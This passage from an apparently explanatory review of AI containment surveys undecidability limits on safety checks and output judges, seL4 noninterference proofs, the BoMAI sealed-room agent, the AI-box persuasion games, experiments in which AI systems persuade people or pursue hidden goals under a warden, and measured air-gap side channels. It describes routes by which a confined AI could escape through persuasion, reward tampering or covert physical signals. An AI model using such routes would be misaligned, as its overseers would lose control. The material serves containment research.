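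Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that approximate methods can make progress on undecidable problems, with a small but nonzero error rate, and that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They object that a machine with such restrictions could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This claim about usefulness may be true, but their theorem does not prove it.

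One of their illustrations now supports the other side. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether it was the champion, because some 40 rivals might or might not run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. This confirmed that the known machine was the champion, though the general problem remains undecidable.

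### Barriers that do not predict

Alfonseca and colleagues model harm as a single labelled instruction. A gate that blocks this instruction makes HaltHarm safe without predicting whether *T* will stop, because it only has to recognise the instruction when it arrives.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) described a general version of this idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that no algorithm can judge every AI, but point out that developers can choose to build systems that always stop. If such a system takes inputs of *L* bits, people could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, but even 100 bits would require about 10³⁰ tests. A more practical option is to add a judge, a function that checks the system's outputs. When the judge rejects an output, the system sends a default answer that the judge accepts. For example, a program that should report a probability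 may sometimes produce 1.3 or −0.2. An extra step that changes any number above 1 to 1 and any number below 0 to 0 fixes this without any analysis of the program.

The guarantee holds only if the system stops, because the judge needs an output to examine. Melo and colleagues warn that a loop can break the guarantee, as when developers build an agent by running a language model repeatedly. Limiting the loop to a fixed number of steps makes the agent stop, but a judge that examines outputs one at a time may still approve a series that is harmful as a whole.

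Defining the judge is the hardest part, because a judge cannot reliably enforce a rule such as "nobody will come to harm by following this advice". Whether harm follows depends on the keepers and the world as well as on the text. For example, any judge that missed the side effect of the advice given by Vinge's prisoner would approve it. A judge can enforce "the answer is on this list" with certainty, which is a strong argument for the short lists that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed.

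*The Two Boundaries* (2026) presents this as a choice for designers, who can either restrict what programs can express or accept that no algorithm can check the behaviour of all of them. Its companion, *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), contains machine-checked proofs and separates two levels of control. Designers can limit a program's structure, for instance by giving it no way to send or receive data. Whether its outputs are correct or trustworthy remains undecidable, because that depends on how they relate to the outside world.

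### What a gatekeeper can check

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, extended the halting-problem argument by asking what evidence could support each verdict. His gatekeeper may read a program's code and run it for as long as necessary, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Rule for the program | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
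|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds | No | No |
| Give every customer an answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first *T* steps only | Yes | Yes, but for some programs at a cost of about *T* steps |

A gatekeeper who sees a program open the safe has proof of a violation, but a million steps without one don't prove that the next step is safe. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote in November 2026. Secrecy is harder to check than whether the safe stays shut. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one falls behind, the gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether that run has finished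 or is just slow.

Simulations with 2.2 million random programs led him to describe the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring for ordinary software, but much less so for a superhuman mind, which could deliberately write the rare programs that cause trouble. He proposes that the gatekeeper use a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, instead of trying to classify every program. The list will omit some harmless programs, just as Yampolskiy's safe questions leave out many harmless answers.

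Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to Melo and colleagues' solution in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He grants that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, although the check may take impossibly long. But he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a certified safety property will survive the next rewrite. He also argues that using a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because an AI able to audit a general AI would need its own supervisor.

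This is a serious problem for keepers who plan to certify a mind once and then let it improve itself. It matters less to keepers who rely on a gate, because the gate applies the same check to every output, whichever version of the mind produced it. But they must be sure the mind cannot rewrite the gate or send signals around it.

### Noninterference

Computer scientists have a precise definition of sending no signals. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced *noninterference*, a theory that researchers at the institute SRI developed. A confined user does not interfere with an outside observer if nothing the confined user does can influence what the observer later sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from everyone who uses the system, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with the confined user's commands deleted. If view(*w*) is what the observer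 sees after *w*, then noninterference means that

view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*)) for every possible sequence *w*.

Suppose Ada is confined and Ben is outside. Each can type "add", which raises a counter by one, or "read", which shows its value. Ada adds, Ben adds, Ada adds again, and Ben reads. If each has a separate counter, Ben sees 1. Ada's commands never change his counter, so in any sequence he sees what he would have seen without them. If they share one counter, Ben sees 3 with her commands and 1 without them, so Ada can send him a number.

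The definition also covers unintended leaks. If Ada and Ben shared Lampson's file locks, what Ben saw would depend on what Ada did, so the system would not meet the definition.

Swapping the roles gives the condition for preventing inward leaks. If deleting Ben's commands never changes what Ada sees, she learns nothing from him. Keepers who silently watch a simulated world can satisfy this condition, since its inhabitants see the same things whether or not anyone is watching. But the keepers cannot also satisfy the outward condition. This is a formal version of Chalmers's objection to a leakproof world.

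Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a lecture on the 1982 paper, distinguishes the security policy from the model of the system. A proof shows that the model obeys the policy. If the model omits time, the proof cannot rule out a signal sent through delays.

### A kernel with a proof

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first complete machine-checked proof of secure information flow for a general-purpose microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use the memory and the processor. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that implement seL4, not just a simplified description of them.

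The kernel divides a computer into partitions. In one example with two partitions, Partition 1 can write to a page of memory that Partition 2 can only read, and can send Partition 2 notifications. Information flows from Partition 1 to Partition 2 but never back.

The property proved for seL4 is a version of noninterference called *nonleakage*. If two possible states of the whole machine look the same to a partition *p*, to the scheduler that decides which partition runs, and to every partition that the policy allows to send information to *p* over the next *n* steps, then the two states must still look the same to *p* after those *n* steps. The contents of all other partitions can differ completely without affecting what *p* can observe. This version suits seL4 because the partitions run on a fixed timetable. Nonleakage allows a partition to detect that the others have run, but not what they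 did.

Murray and colleagues assumed that all the software in the partitions is malicious, works together, and knows the code and configuration of the entire system. The proof covers any sequence of instructions, so within the model a superhuman mind is no more able to leak a secret than simple malware is. It could leak one only by exploiting something that the model gets wrong or leaves out.

This is a much better position than that of Lampson, who could block only the channels he thought of. Work on the proof revealed channels that surprised even people who had used seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears. A program could therefore detect whether another partition still held a permission by giving up its own. The team solved this by requiring an extra copy of each such permission in a place that no partition can reach. They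 also had to change the scheduler because the original's scheduling decisions leaked information, according to Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Verified information flow security*.

The information-flow work took about 51 person-months. It built on an earlier proof that the code matches its specification, which took about 25 person-years. That is little effort for a project to confine a superhuman mind.

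The proof depends on several assumptions that a confined mind might attack. Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly code work correctly. They also assumed that the partitions are configured properly, that the machine has one processor, and that devices cannot write directly to memory. An attack like RowHammer would violate the hardware assumption, and the model does not cover radio signals or heat.

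The largest omission is timing. A partition can slightly overrun its turn by making a request to the kernel just before the turn ends. Programs can also affect one another's speed through shared caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Murray and colleagues thought that on ordinary modern hardware people could at best reduce the bandwidth of these timing channels.

Later work has narrowed this gap. *Time Protection* (2018) described isolation in memory, but not in time, as a solved problem. *fence.t.s* (2024) tested a processor instruction that a system runs whenever it switches between programs. Used with an experimental version of seL4, the instruction removed every visible relation between a hostile program's secret and the running time of a spying program on the same processor core. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) states the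 protection mathematically, so that researchers can connect it to the existing seL4 proofs. The full verification was still in progress in 2025, when Liang's *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* addressed one part of it.

*Granite* (2026) offers a method for proving that a processor's timing reveals no more than a written contract permits. One common contract allows timing to depend on the memory addresses a program uses, the branches it takes, and the inputs to certain slow instructions. Software can then keep data secret by never letting it affect any of these.

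### How much may flow

Keepers cannot use a mind's answers while holding it to strict noninterference, which requires that they see the same thing whatever the mind does. Their decisions depend on what they see, so under noninterference they would make the same decisions whatever it did, and they might as well switch it off. Better engineering can control the route that information takes and how much gets through, but it cannot remove this conflict.

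The seL4 proof is useful for controlling the route a mind's messages take. It allows *intransitive* policies, under which the mind may send messages to a checking program and the checking program may send messages to the keepers, but the mind cannot send anything to the keepers directly. Within the model, the proof guarantees that nothing bypasses the checker. Any design with a judge or a fixed list of answers needs this guarantee, but the proof does not help decide what the checker should let through.

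The usual measure of the amount is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Under noninterference, the keepers' view reveals zero bits about the mind's behaviour. *fence.t.s* applies the same measure to timing channels. Keepers could reduce the one bit in a yes-or-no answer by having a device reverse one answer in ten at random, which lowers the maximum to

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

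But they would then receive the wrong answer a tenth of the time. Random noise weakens a useful answer as much as it weakens a hidden message, because the same bit carries both.

### The agent in the sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to remove the mind's reason for misusing the channel. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), learns which actions bring it the most reward. A very capable agent of this kind might get even more reward by seizing control of the reward system and disabling anyone who could interfere.

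BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets zero for any remaining steps. A time limit ensures that every episode ends. The agent chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when that reward is already fixed. It could perhaps persuade the operator to open the door, but doing so would not increase its reward.

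This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation, which it has to learn from experience. Cohen and colleagues identify one way it might go wrong. The agent might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. The two beliefs fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent with the second belief has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that will later change the stored number.

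They address this by making the agent favour *world-models*, its possible explanations of how actions lead to rewards, that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, ten extra cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of ten billion. A model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, so that during the episode it has to represent only the room. A model in which outside events change the current reward must also represent some of the outside, which should take more memory.

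Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the agent's own actions in that episode cause. Their safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every model the agent uses is benign) = 1.

With a severe enough memory penalty, the agent will almost certainly lose any incentive to shape the outside world and never regain it. Another theorem shows that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes, less and less often, to show it what to do. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to become vastly superhuman, but they prove only that it at least matches the mentor.

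Both theorems assume that the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers. The safety theorem also assumes that any accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model, that no information leaves the sealed room during an episode, and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, and found that the programs that did well on larger tasks tended to use larger neural networks. They did not test whether adding an outside world to a model of a room always takes more memory, and they say they have not settled the matter.

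Another weakness is that the theorem guarantees only that the agent eventually becomes safe, without giving a date or a value of β that is small enough. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but keepers would have to rely on it during the period that the theorem does not cover. A severe penalty also reduces the starting weight of the true model, which loosens the proved limit on how much the agent needs its mentor.

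Nobody can build BoMAI as its designers define it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. A commenter in the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that it also compares every possible sequence of actions, which means about 10³⁰ sequences for an episode with 100 yes-or-no choices. A practical version would need shortcuts, and the theorem would not automatically apply to it. BoMAI also pursues its reward by definition, whereas Melo and colleagues warn that a large trained model might pursue the intended objective in training and switch to a different one in use.

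The room is closer to something people could build. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum around each inner box and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into a vacuum layer, the system wipes the computer's memory and explosives destroy the whole structure, killing the operator. They consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining. They also checked whether an operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and found that a person stops about one every few years. They aim to keep information leakage below a chosen number of bits, not to reduce it to zero.

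Even if all of this works, an agent with no interest in the outside world has no reason to protect it. Cohen and colleagues consider whether the agent might threaten the operator with an outside disaster to get a higher reward. They reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since the agent can act outside only through the operator. But an operator who does nothing also gets no use from the agent's answers.

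They worry less about deception, because keepers who discover a faulty answer can return with a better understanding of the problem and ask the agent for the strongest argument against its next proposal. This works when people discover the fault before it does much damage. But the operator has to grade each answer before the door opens. An operator can check a mathematical proof inside the room but can't test a cancer treatment there, so the agent earns its reward for a treatment that sounds convincing.

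## Role-play and persuasion experiments with human keepers

Vinge expected keepers to free a superhuman mind by following its advice, and Chalmers expected them to want to release it. Both predictions are as much about people as about machines, so researchers can test parts of them without a superhuman mind. Hobbyists began testing them with role-playing games in 2002, and controlled trials with real AI systems followed much later.

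### The AI-box games

People kept telling Yudkowsky that an AI in sealed hardware, with one text link to its programmers, could not get out until they were convinced it was safe. He answered that it would convince them. When they said that nothing it typed could change their minds, he offered to play the AI himself in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay the keeper $10 if the keeper did not let him out. Nathan Russell accepted in March 2002 and David McFadzean accepted in July, for $20, and both let him out.

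The players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules, which most later players adapted. Under these rules, one keeper alone decides whether to release the AI. The keeper must keep talking until the time is up but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie, and invents the AI's history and the results of any test the keeper runs on it. The rules forbid real-world bribes and threats. A release counts only if the keeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so a keeper who accepts the blueprint for a dangerous device has not lost.

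Vinge's prisoner would lose under these rules because its advice frees it only as a side effect. The games test Chalmers's prediction and can miss this kind of release. In one game the keeper formally won because the first-time AI player never got out, but the player did obtain the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, live video from mobile phone users, and the release of nanobots into the atmosphere.

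At first Yudkowsky played only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he describes three more games against people who were just curious and had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. Overall he won three of five games, but only one of the three played for thousands of dollars.

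The keeper who lost that one game later said he had meant to be indifferent to the money and wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He still favoured boxing where it made sense, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to win. Yudkowsky's two losses fit this view, though they are only two games. Russell Wallace, one of the keepers who held out, took the question of release seriously, but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it", according to the hostile wiki article *AI-box experiment*.

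Players normally reveal only the result. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading a winning argument, deciding that it would not have worked on them, and concluding that nothing would. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015), a player's account, gave readers enough detail to react this way. One commented that, if worried about an unfriendly AI, they would never have done what the keeper did. The reader may well have been right. Secrecy stops sceptics from wrongly concluding that no argument would work on them, but it also hides cases in which a keeper gave in too easily.

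It also leaves room for fraud. A keeper might take a bribe, or claim to have lost in order to publicise the danger of AI. Yudkowsky denied bribing anyone, and if he had arranged his early wins, he would have had little reason to take on strangers for money and lose. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

### Replications

The most persistent imitator was a blogger called Tuxedage, whose record as the AI stood at three wins and three losses at the end of 2013. The best documented of these games is the win against a keeper called SoundLogic, which Tuxedage reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Someone else read the logs and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. Tuxedage won the other game in the title as the keeper. Tuxedage then raised the price to $300 a game, plus $450 for a win, and chose opponents by how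 much they would pay. Tuxedage reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that the keepers won both of those games.

SoundLogic's later comments are more informative than the score. When asked whether letting the AI out had been the right decision, SoundLogic thought about it for a while and said no, but also said it had been more like a phase that lasted quite a while than a momentary lapse. Reconsidering later would not help a keeper who had already released a real superhuman mind.

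In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who posts as Datawitch describes being certain of beating a housemate called Ra. They played for about four hours, with no money at stake, and Datawitch gave in. Datawitch also defends the secrecy rule on privacy grounds, saying the conversation would have gone differently if either of them had expected to see it online.

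The keeper in *AI Box Role Plays* held out, but their confidence that they could resist a superhuman mind fell from more than 30 percent before the game to under 10 percent afterwards. The keeper also thought there was a good chance they would have lost if the situation had been real.

| Games | AI released | AI held |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky as the AI, stakes of $10 and $20 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky as the AI, stakes in the thousands | 1 | 2 |
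| Tuxedage as the AI | 3 | 3 |
| Tuxedage as the keeper | 0 | 1 |
| *AI Box Role Plays* | 0 | 1 |
| pinkgothic | 1 | 0 |
| Datawitch as the keeper | 1 | 0 |
| First-time AI player who obtained the hospital databases | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

An even score is very weak evidence of how often keepers lose, because a keeper who refuses for two hours has little to write about. Tuxedage believed that people had played a great many games and that AI wins were the exception. Two readers of Datawitch's account said they had won as keepers, and one suspected that such wins usually go unreported.

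The players also came largely from one online community, whose members take AI danger seriously and pride themselves on following arguments. The wiki article objects that Yudkowsky beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. A commenter under Tuxedage's report recalled a series of games with keepers from outside the community, in which all but one let the AI out. The exception was a woman who considered AI immoral and refused to discuss it past a certain point. The commenter warned that this memory was extremely fallible, so it does little to answer the objection.

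### What a game can show

Some readers could not see what Datawitch's defeat had to do with AI safety. Datawitch knew that releasing Ra would harm nobody, whereas a real keeper would believe that a mistake might be catastrophic. Datawitch replied that the game is much easier for the keeper in other ways. It lasts a few hours instead of a career, the AI can escape only by persuasion, and a human plays the AI. Datawitch did not claim that these differences cancel out, and thought that even a win would have been weak evidence about whether a keeper could resist a real superhuman mind.

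Adding money does not make the game realistic either. It makes the keeper try harder, but it also gives them a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the imaginary world. A real keeper who became convinced that release was best for everyone would have no $5,000 bet to lose, but might risk their job, their reputation and perhaps their liberty. These risks are hard to include in the game because the rules let the AI player supply the backstory, including that nobody will be punished.

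Yudkowsky's defenders have a good reply to complaints about the small number of games. His opponents claimed that nothing anyone could say would persuade them, and a single honest counterexample refutes that claim. If a human can persuade a keeper in two hours, a mind with more time and greater skill at persuasion presumably can too. Even a low success rate matters for security. If a mind has a 1 percent chance of talking its keeper into switching off every other barrier, adding more barriers will not bring the risk below 1 percent.

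The games show that keepers can lose, which is reason enough not to rely on one person's resolve. Babcock and colleagues cite them in advising against two-way conversations with a sufficiently clever machine, which seems a reasonable precaution. But the games do not show that a superhuman mind would nearly always win, or that a better arrangement of keepers would fail. One reader of Datawitch's account was confident enough to bet $10,000 against $1,000 on holding out against any human. An AI player with a better than 1-in-11 chance of winning would profit on average from taking that bet.

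### Trained guards and several keys

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the role-play games with prisons. Guards rarely let prisoners go voluntarily, even when the prisoners are cleverer than they are, and few people would expect Yudkowsky to talk his way out of jail in an afternoon. The essay concludes that AI safety researchers make poor keepers because they have thought a lot about strange AI scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds. It recommends people with a simple, firm morality, perhaps prison guards or spies who have been selected or trained to resist new arguments.

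A commenter objected to comparing keepers with prison guards, because most prisoners have little to offer and a guard who frees one will very probably be caught. A superhuman mind, by contrast, could offer a cure for a disease. A keeper would also face punishment, but the comparison shows only that guards resist the offers prisoners can make. It supports choosing stubborn keepers more than it supports trusting them with something much more persuasive than a prisoner.

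Even trained keepers have sympathies. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) describes a hypothetical alien AI run in a box on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The paper notes that even under a military regime, the staff would have their own feelings and go home after work, and the AI might express terrible pain.

In a real case from 2022, Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that his conversations with LaMDA led him to believe it was sentient, and that he went public. LaMDA was not confined, so he had no barrier to open, and one case cannot show how often this happens. But he was an employee assigned to test the system, and it changed his mind even though it was far from superhuman and was not trying to persuade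 him.

Requiring several people to agree is the more promising reform. Security specialists would be unlikely to leave one person alone with something they considered dangerous and persuasive. They would have several people present, remove anyone who seemed to be wavering, and use locks or cryptography so that no individual could open the barrier. Suppose there are three keepers and the mind has an even chance of persuading each one, independently of the others. If all three must consent, it gets out one time in eight. If any of them can open the barrier alone, it gets out seven times in eight, which is worse than having a single keeper.

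The chances would not be independent, because all three keepers would hear the same arguments and the first to be persuaded could try to persuade the others. Yudkowsky suggested several games with committees, including one in which the AI can talk secretly to each member, but said he did not have time to run them himself. The sceptics are therefore right that his results do not cover the arrangement a careful organisation would choose, but there is also no record of games in which that arrangement succeeded.

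### AI systems against expert persuaders

Real AI systems can now play the persuader. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) used a setting based on the Stanford prison experiment, but language models played both the guard and the prisoner, so it does not measure how well people resist persuasion.

The best evidence with human listeners comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

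The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

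| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the unpolitical chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. That result matters because donors had to give up money, which changing a rating does not require.

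Hackenburg and colleagues also found that limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made it less persuasive. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI had to write replies of about 51 words at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Keepers could easily impose such a limit, and it would remove part of the speed advantage that Vinge gave his prisoner. But the limit removed only about 30 percent of the AI's effect, leaving it as persuasive as the best humans in the trial, and a superhuman mind might be much more persuasive in 51 words.

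Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so these figures measure only the immediate change. That would be a serious limitation for most political purposes, but it matters less for a keeper, who has to stay persuaded only long enough to open the barrier.

Shifting someone's view on a policy question by about 14 points is much less than persuading a keeper to release a confined mind. Unlike the participants, a keeper would have a duty to hold their position, instructions to treat the other party as an enemy, and terrible consequences to fear if they gave way. But a keeper might also talk to the mind every day for years, and the AI systems in the trial were not superhuman in general. The results make it much harder to argue that text is too weak a medium for persuasion or that machines lack the human qualities it requires, but they don't provide an estimate of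 how often a forewarned keeper would yield.

### Steering a decision

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested something closer to a keeper's choice. Each of 120 people made four decisions in conversation with an AI, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, the AI was a coding assistant helping to set up a website. Its hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, which would be a small-scale release.

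Across the four scenarios, 65.4 percent of decisions served the hostile AI's goal. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because some people would have made the same choice anyway. The fairer comparison is with participants who had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned them of suspected manipulation. For them the figure was 30.4 percent. In the file-access scenario, the warden reduced the hostile AI's success by 39 percentage points, although the warden was a weaker model and could only advise.

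This is encouraging for keepers who cannot match the mind they are guarding. A warden that can recognise that something is wrong does not need to out-argue the hostile AI. But the two models in the trial were fairly close in ability, and a superhuman mind could tailor its messages to get past the warden as well as to persuade the keeper. Even with the warden, the hostile AI got its way in almost a third of cases, which would be far too many if a single wrong decision could not be undone.

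Wachowiak and colleagues also tested whether the AI did better when given information about its target. In half of the hostile conversations, it received the person's personality scores and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This made no significant difference in any scenario, and the effect in the file-access scenario was almost zero. Keepers who hide their identities from a confined mind may therefore gain less than they hope. But the sample was small, and a short questionnaire reveals much less than a housemate knows. Tuxedage advised keepers never to play against a friend, partly because a friend can tailor the arguments.

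When the AI was honest, having a warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the appropriate decision. In the hiring scenario, for instance, the warden too often warned that a fair discussion of the candidates was an attempt to steer the decision. Results were better in the file-access scenario, where people who became wary of an honest assistant usually offered to upload the particular files it needed or paste in the relevant text instead of refusing outright.

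## Laboratory measurements of physical side channels

Keepers who can resist every argument a confined mind makes still have to worry about the computer it runs on. A computer draws current, warms up, makes noise and gives off radio waves, and all of these change with what it is computing. Unplugging the network cable doesn't stop them. A mind that could control any of these effects might use it to send a message past its keepers. Researchers have been testing this side-channel objection to isolated machines on real hardware for more than 25 years.

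### Signals out of a disconnected computer

In a typical experiment, researchers put a program on a computer with no network connection. The program varies some part of the computer's activity to represent ones and zeros, and the researchers test whether a nearby receiver can read them. Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos (2022), in *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel*, compared 21 such channels, most of them the work of Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel.

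Heat is the slowest medium. According to *LED-it-GO* (2017), one PC can send between 1 and 8 bits an hour to another over 40 centimetres by warming the other's temperature sensors. *LED-it-GO* itself introduced a channel that uses a hard drive's activity light, which reached 4,000 bits a second but needs a line of sight between the light and the receiver. *DiskFiltration* (2016) describes a 2013 experiment in which computers exchanged 20 bits a second over almost 20 metres, using sound close to the upper limit of human hearing.

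Radio is the most worrying medium because it is fast and passes through walls. Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, measured the radio waves that ordinary PCs give off when they use their memory. At 100 bits a second, the receiver made no errors at seven metres. At 1,000 bits a second, it worked up to three metres, with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong. Zhan and colleagues used another signal that memory emits to send up to 300,000 bits a second, and they received the signal through walls 15 centimetres thick. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPEST-LoRa*, picked up signals from a video cable 87.5 metres away with the monitor switched off.

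The newest channel is one of the slowest. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) had a computer send data by controlling the power state of devices plugged into its USB ports. A phone's charging indicator transmitted about one bit every four or five seconds, and the light on a mouse transmitted one bit a second. Some combinations of computer and device produced no readable signal.

| Medium | Highest rate | Greatest distance | Figures from |
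|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between neighbouring computers | 1–8 bits an hour | 0.4 m | *LED-it-GO* |
| USB power | 0.2–1 bit a second | needs an attached device | Choi and colleagues |
| Magnetic field of a processor | 5 bits a second | 0.12 m | Zhan and colleagues |
| Near-ultrasonic sound | 20 bits a second | 19.7 m | *DiskFiltration* |
| Current in the mains wiring | 1,000 bits a second | along the wiring | Zhan and colleagues |
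| Radio from memory activity | 1,000 bits a second | 7 m, at a tenth of that rate | Guri |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits a second | 20 m, in line of sight | Zhan and colleagues |
| Radio from a video cable | 21,600 bits a second | 87.5 m | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio from the memory's clock | 300,000 bits a second | over 6 m | Zhan and colleagues |

The highest rate and the greatest distance in a row may come from different tests. Even so, the last five channels in the table all carry at least 1,000 bits a second, ten times what counted as high under the old US guideline on covert channels. Software barriers do little to stop them. When Guri ran the transmitting program inside a virtual machine, a standard tool for isolating software, the error rate stayed below 1 percent.

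### Signals into a disconnected computer

Until recently, the known ways of sending data into an isolated computer relied on a sensor, such as a microphone, a camera or a thermometer. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) tested whether devices with no radio and no suitable sensor could still receive radio signals. The 14 small devices tested included a drone and eight hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, some of which their makers advertise as air-gapped. All 14 responded, because the wiring on the circuit board picks up the waves and a component that measures voltages registers the effect.

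Staat and colleagues received 1,000 bits a second without error three metres from the board they studied most closely. At 20 metres, about 6 percent of the bits were wrong, which standard error correction could repair. They also received data five metres away behind a concrete wall. In a cruder test, they could still make out the pattern of bits at 100,000 bits a second.

These were bare circuit boards, and the transmitter for the longest distance used about 20 watts. The result may not carry over to a large server in a metal case, but it does make an old worry seem less far-fetched. In 2017, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* listed reprogramming ordinary components to act as radios among several extreme strategies that futurists had speculated about and that "may seem unlikely". Experimenters have now made such components send radio signals and, on different machines,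 receive them.

### A radio that nobody designed

The people who ran these experiments understood radio and were looking for a channel, but an earlier experiment produced one by accident. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, in this case at 25 kilohertz. An evolutionary algorithm tried many random circuits, kept the best, varied them and tried again. It tested the circuits on real hardware, a board with ten transistors and electronic switches that could connect them in a great many ways.

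Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, and the experimenters found that these were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, with the printed tracks on the board serving as an aerial. The algorithm had no information about radio, but the scoring rule rewarded a strong output, and the amplified radio signal provided one.

Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced such a result, because a simulation contains only the interactions between circuit and surroundings that its programmer thought to include. For the same reason, keepers who test their hardware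 in simulation will miss any side channel that the programmer did not anticipate.

The experiment is weaker evidence about software than it may seem, because the algorithm could rewire its transistors freely and a program on an ordinary processor can't. However, Staat and colleagues only had to change the settings of standard chips, not rewire them. The evolved radio mainly shows that blind trial and error, with no knowledge of physics and nothing to communicate, can find such a channel while searching for something else.

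### Memory that alters its neighbours

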